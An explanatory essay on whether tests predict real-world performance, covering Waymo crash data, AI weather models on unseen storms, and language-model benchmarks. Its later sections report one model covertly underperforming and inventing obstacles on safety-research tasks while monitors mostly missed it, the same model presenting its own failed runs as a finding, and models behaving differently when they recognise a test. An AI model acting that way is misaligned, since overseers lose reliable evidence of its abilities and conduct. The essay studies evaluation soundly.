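Self-driving cars have now covered the distances that looked impossible in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Difference from human benchmark | Crashes avoided |
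| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | −93% | 87 |

The rate in the first row works out to about three crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. The count could easily have been seven or eight by chance, but eight would still be 86% below the benchmark. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashes that cause serious injuries less often than the average driver on these streets.

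The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo doesn't give a separate count of deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

These are the company's own figures, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found that the driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles.

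The human crash rate is less certain, because police never hear about many crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

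Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with almost no snow, and pools every version of the software. It therefore can't establish how the latest version would perform on a motorway or in a Minnesota winter. The improvement also varied by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it, so the overall figure could change with the kind of driving.

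Asked whether its cars can handle every challenge human drivers meet, Waymo says its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle many of them. This is a good argument about situations that regularly cause crashes, such as a driver running a red light. It provides little evidence about a situation that arises once in a hundred million miles, because failing every time would add only two or three crashes to the total.

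In one such situation, in Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car mispredicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The damage was minor, and Waymo recalled the software two months later. It attributed the mispredictions to the mismatch between the pickup's orientation and its movement. Human drivers probably won't repeat each other's strange mistakes, but every car in a fleet may have the same fault. A rare condition that affects a whole city could therefore cause many failures at once, even if failures had looked independent for years.

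### Estimating how much remains unseen

Developers can use the number of conditions they have seen exactly once to estimate how often they will meet a new one, even without knowing what it will be. This method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 drives and sorted what happened in them into types of scenario, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right". In 40 of the drives, there was a type that appeared in no other drive. Imagine setting aside one drive at random and comparing it with the other 9,999. It would contain something new if it were one of those 40, which has a chance of

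40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

If the next drive is like the ones already recorded, its chance of containing a new type is also about 0.4%. The company can expect around four such drives in the next thousand, or slightly fewer, since each discovery leaves fewer types to find.

The result depends on how the company defines its types. If every object in the road counts as an "obstacle", a mattress is nothing new, but if mattresses and ladders are separate types, each may appear only once. The estimate would be zero if all driving counted as one type, and 100% if every drive counted as its own type. The definitions need to separate situations that the car might handle differently, but developers may not know which situations those are. For example, a "towed vehicle" type would have grouped the pickup in Phoenix with every vehicle towed normally.

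The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous the new types will be. If one in 100 led to a crash, there would be a crash from this cause every 25,000 drives, but the company has to get the figure of one in 100 from somewhere else. Like the rule of three, the method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so ten thousand summer drives can't provide an estimate for winter.

Still, the method is useful because new types of scenario are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure how often they occur over thousands of drives instead of hundreds of millions of miles. If the figure is still 0.4% after a year of testing, the company has good reason to delay removing the human driver.

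### Hiding the strongest storms from a weather model

Researchers can directly test how a weather forecasting model performs in conditions it was not trained on by removing those conditions from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses each prediction to make the next. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the records.

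Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. Lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues made five sets of training data from global weather records for 1979 to 2015, and trained five copies of the network on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of which had pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in the records.

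| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| All data containing tropical storms of about Category 3 or above | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | In that ocean, below 970 hPa for many storms |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | In that ocean, below 970 hPa for many storms |

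The random removal shows that the failure in the third row did not come from having less data. Those networks had seen no tropical pressure below 988 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm already stronger than that, the networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

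The usual scores did not show the fault either. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones, and the paths of strong cyclones about as accurately as the others. A weather agency that compared the networks only on these measures would have had no reason to avoid the ones that couldn't forecast disastrous storms.

The results for transfer between oceans are more encouraging. A network trained without any strong storms from the Western Pacific could still forecast one there if its training data included strong storms from elsewhere, although usually less well than a network trained on everything. It did about as well for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. All the networks had also been trained on storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of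 storm work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from temperature differences between air masses.

Sorting storms by how they work correctly identifies which forecasts were likely to fail here. Sorting by ocean would have misidentified them because it treats the Western Pacific storms as new, and so would sorting by pressure, which treats the missing tropical storms as familiar. But sorting storms by how they work requires a theory of what is being modeled. Meteorologists have such a theory, while the makers of pedestrian detectors mostly lack one.

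FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted storms' locations better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. This is partly because the standard weather records used for training underestimate cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

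Better data can therefore correct much of the error on strong storms. But Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results don't show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data. Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn this way to fail in the same way, but they tested only one model.

### Simulating rare cases

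When too few extreme storms have occurred, researchers can try to simulate them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions that would send Fiona towards the American coast, where Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. They found a version of Fiona with a path like Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower, and obtained similar results for four other hurricanes.

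An emergency planner can use such a storm to check evacuation routes, but it comes without an estimate of its probability. Another technique, rare-event sampling, can provide one. Suppose a storm has to pass through six stages to become extreme, with a one-in-ten chance at each, so that one storm in a million becomes extreme. Researchers run 1,000 simulations and keep the 100 or so that pass the first stage. They make slightly altered copies of these until they have 1,000 again, run those to the second stage, and repeat the process for the remaining stages. After about 6,000 runs, they have around 100 extreme storms and an estimate of one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs, on average, to produce one extreme storm.

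Errors in the simulator multiply in the same way. If the true chance at each stage is one in 20, extreme storms are 64 times rarer than the estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate because, as Smith objects, running a simulator doesn't test the model it is built on.

Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to guess which physical simulations are heading towards an extreme, then training AI models on the storms those simulations produce. They are more doubtful about storms produced by generative AI, because nobody had shown that such models could produce realistic extremes beyond those in their training data. There is more reason to trust a simulator built on the equations of physics about a storm that has never happened, because the same equations govern ordinary weather, and forecasters check them against it every day.

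Driving simulators have no comparable equations for how people behave, but their makers can use real cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare on the road. But fatal human crashes include only situations that people handled badly, so they leave out those that people handle easily and a self-driving car might not, such as following a pickup that is being towed backwards.

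Once that collision had happened, engineers could simulate it at hundreds of angles and speeds, and use a test track to repeat any failure they found. Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for estimating how often they will occur on the road, because a track test can confirm a single failure but not how often the conditions for it arise.

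## Whether tests of general-purpose models predict their behaviour in use

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both use the same streets and anyone can count crashes per mile. General-purpose language models have no comparable unit of use because people give them such different tasks. One person uses a model to write to a landlord, another to review a contract, and a third lets it work for hours inside a company's computer system. Companies test these models on many benchmarks before releasing them, and buyers want to know how well the scores predict performance on their own tasks.

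### No population to sample

The guarantees of a held-out test apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the test data. There is no list of all the uses of a general-purpose model to sample from, so test designers have to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. The uses also change as models improve.

GDPx, a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, as other broad benchmarks do. The best models are too expensive for many tasks, so the team tests the fields where it expects those models to matter most. This choice makes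 the results useful to an investor who follows the leading models, but a town council would learn little from them.

A simple formula shows why the choice matters. Let sₖ be a model's score on tasks of type k, and wₖ the share of a user's work that is of that type. The score that matters to this user is

S = Σ wₖ · sₖ

Suppose model A scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on software, while model B scores 75% on both. An index that weights the two equally gives each model 75%. If the weights instead match a firm whose work is nine-tenths software and one-tenth mathematics, A scores 63% and B still scores 75%.

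Real models, too, are stronger in some areas than in others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

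### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Many benchmarks are named after a construct, such as reasoning, rather than a type of task. Researchers choose tasks that they hope will reveal the construct. For example, GSM8K uses school maths word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. An answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the official one.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully researchers make these choices. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A group of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

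| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some test items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

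Almost half the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from data that was easy to get, which can distort what they measure. AIME, for instance, is a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

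Benchmarks can also measure skills other than the one they are meant to test. About a fifth of those in the review required answers in a particular format, and a model that reasons well but gets the format wrong receives a lower score for reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately and letting the model try again.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts who rated the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also records what researchers reported, and a benchmark may predict performance in use even if its makers never checked. Newer benchmarks are not obviously better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight in October 2026, verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information about the other four.

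Psychologists have a numerical way to check whether tests measure a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models. Benchmarks for the same ability should give similar results, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with benchmarks for other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest model of this treats each benchmark's score x as a mixture of a hidden ability η and an error ε peculiar to that benchmark:

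x = λη + ε

If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same ability is the product of their λs. Two good mathematics benchmarks, each with a λ of 0.9, should correlate at 0.81 across models. If legal reasoning is a separate ability that correlates with mathematics at 0.5, a mathematics benchmark and an equally good legal one should correlate at about 0.4. But newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation between the two abilities may be higher. If it is 0.95, the benchmarks should correlate at about 0.77. With scores from only a few dozen models, it would be hard to distinguish 0.77 from 0.81, and so to tell whether the benchmarks measure two abilities or one.

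Four multiple-choice tests may also give similar results because they all reward skill at multiple choice, in which case their errors are not independent. Even perfect agreement between benchmarks doesn't establish that any of them predicts what happens when a model is used at work.

A model can show some of the behaviours that count as "alignment" and lack others. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 37.6% on the GDPx tasks labelled "alignment", four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model "pretty misaligned". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he complains that it often fails to work out what the user wants and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate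 highly.

His evidence is his own impression and a collection of mostly negative user comments, which is not a representative sample. But both judgements could be correct, because asking before opening someone's insurance file and doing what a user meant are different parts of what people call alignment. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring each part of a multi-part construct separately.

### The software around the model

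A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward during a game. The other setup uses an adapter suited to the model provider's system. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

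The table's September results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its December figures for two other models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter also made testing cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with it and $26,000 without. In the standard setup, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored over 98% at both levels.

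ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed a shorthand for tracking what was happening, which together were in effect a world model. Memory may matter so much because a player that loses part of such a record has to work it out again.

In the summer, OpenAI had already been puzzled that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these games, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the low scores. When the company turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed histories, the score tripled. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol now completed all six levels. Tests can therefore underestimate a model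 as well as overestimate it, which matters if the test is supposed to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

Neither setup gives the one true score. The standard one lets ARC Prize compare providers on equal terms. The adapter results are more relevant to a company that builds its product with OpenAI's own memory features. A company that has written its own software may get a score close to either figure, or to neither.

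The choice of setup can affect rankings too. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With an adapter, Astra scores 100%, so no model could beat it. Buyers of language models therefore can't assume rankings will be as stable as those Freiesleben and Zezulka found for image classifiers.

An assurance case for a language model has to specify the whole system, including the instructions, tools and memory, which DeepMind's safety case failed to do. Whether a model is adequate for a purpose always depends on how it is used, and for a language model this can change the test score by 30 points or more.

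### Scores and office work

Epoch has compared its benchmark index with how well models do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

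Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of this work. They also warn that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Although Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style, it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

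A model can meet most requirements on average and still rarely produce usable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.65. It will meet all ten only 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time. At 0.82 the figure is about 14%, and at 0.95 it is about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once. But this may be why a model's usefulness can stay low for a long time while its score climbs, then rise quickly.

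Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but they averaged 82% and 65% respectively on the work tasks. Their index scores gave no reason to expect a 17-point difference.

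The difference is less certain than it looks. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 points either way. The tasks also came from one small research organisation, so a law firm might find the opposite order. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra was well ahead of Fable 5.2.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in practice. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, companies sometimes train models to do well on the tests. In Epoch's trials, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. A benchmark made of clearly defined tasks will therefore leave out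 much of the work that models do less well.

### A simulated clinic

Simulation can make tests more like real work. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

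An exam question usually supplies all the relevant facts at once, but in these cases the system had to choose, as doctors do, what information to seek next and when it had enough. Success at this is better evidence of diagnostic ability than a high mark in a licensing exam.

The cases also leave a lot out:

- The patient's body. Nobody can notice in a simulation that a patient is grey and sweating unless someone has put it into the case.
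- The usual mix of patients. A journal prints a case because it is instructive, and someone has already established the answer.
- Colleagues. A generalist with a very puzzling patient would normally ask a specialist.
- The doctor who receives the system's advice, and who may ignore it or trust it too much.
- Everything after the diagnosis, including whether the patient gets better.

The mix of patients probably affects the comparison. The system led by 47 points on the hardest cases and by 33 on the more typical ones, where the lead was smaller mostly because the physicians did better. It might be smaller still among people with ordinary coughs and headaches, although two sets of cases are too few to establish a trend. The study is strong evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis when it can get the necessary information by asking. Whether it would help patients depends on the last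 two items in the list, which only a trial in a clinic can test.

### Models that respond to the test

Unlike a photograph given to an image classifier, a prompt given to a language model may contain clues about whether it comes from a test or a real user. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and may mention invented companies or offer an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. If the model's behaviour depends on such clues, its test results will be misleading even when the tasks are realistic.

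Suppose a model takes some harmful action in one real task in 1,000. It recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and never takes the action in those, but in the other 10% it behaves as it would in use. Testers will see the action about once in 10,000 tasks and underestimate its frequency tenfold, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

OpenAI has found that a model's performance can depend on a task's stated purpose. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. When OpenAI compared matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was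 doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

The study shows that a task's description can reduce the work a model completes by more than a third when the tasks are otherwise matched. A benchmark that presented every task as capabilities research would have overestimated the model's help with safety research. The study didn't compare tests with real use, so it doesn't establish that the model behaves better when it detects a test.

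The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but the company has not found the exact cause. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so finding no gap in one version would have been poor evidence about the next.

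Developers can look for such effects with contrastive tests that change only the description of a task, but they have to guess which part of the description matters. In this case, they had a reason to look because employees had noticed the problem in their daily work.

The grader can introduce errors too. About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a language model to judge at least some answers. In Epoch's November trial, models favoured their own output over better work by people. If a benchmark's grader has the same bias, a model can gain marks by writing answers that resemble the grader's own.

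### Tests drawn from real use

Scores are most informative when the test is a sample of the work itself. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October trial because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is one small success. However, because the task was removed, the published averages leave out something a model could do.

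A company with an established chatbot can apply the same idea on a much larger scale by replaying recent conversations. It takes a random sample of them, removes personal details, and cuts each one off before one of the chatbot's replies. The new model writes the missing reply, and reviewers count how many replies break the company's rules. This gives the test a defined population to sample from, which general-purpose benchmarks lack. The model also has fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the requests.

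Suppose reviewers find 20 bad replies among 100,000 in the replay, and the service produces ten million replies a day. The company should expect about 2,000 bad replies a day after release, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 3,100. It can check this forecast by sampling the new traffic in the first week. If reviewers had found no bad replies in the replay, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 300 a day.

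Repeating this for each release would show how far such forecasts can be trusted, unless the next model differs in an important way, such as being the first that can recognise a replayed conversation.

Replay works less well when the model's replies affect what happens next, because the users in the old conversations were responding to the old model. If the new model gives slightly worse advice at each turn, the harm may build up over an hour-long conversation, and a test of single replies won't show it. Testers can have another model play the user, but then the result depends on how closely that model behaves like real users.

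Agents are harder still to replay, because they send emails, change files and spend money. Testers can't let a new model repeat those actions on real accounts, so they have to simulate the tools, and a flaw in the simulation may let the model recognise that it is being tested. A more capable model may also attract new uses. If customers start letting it manage their payroll, conversations from the month before release will contain few or no examples of that work.
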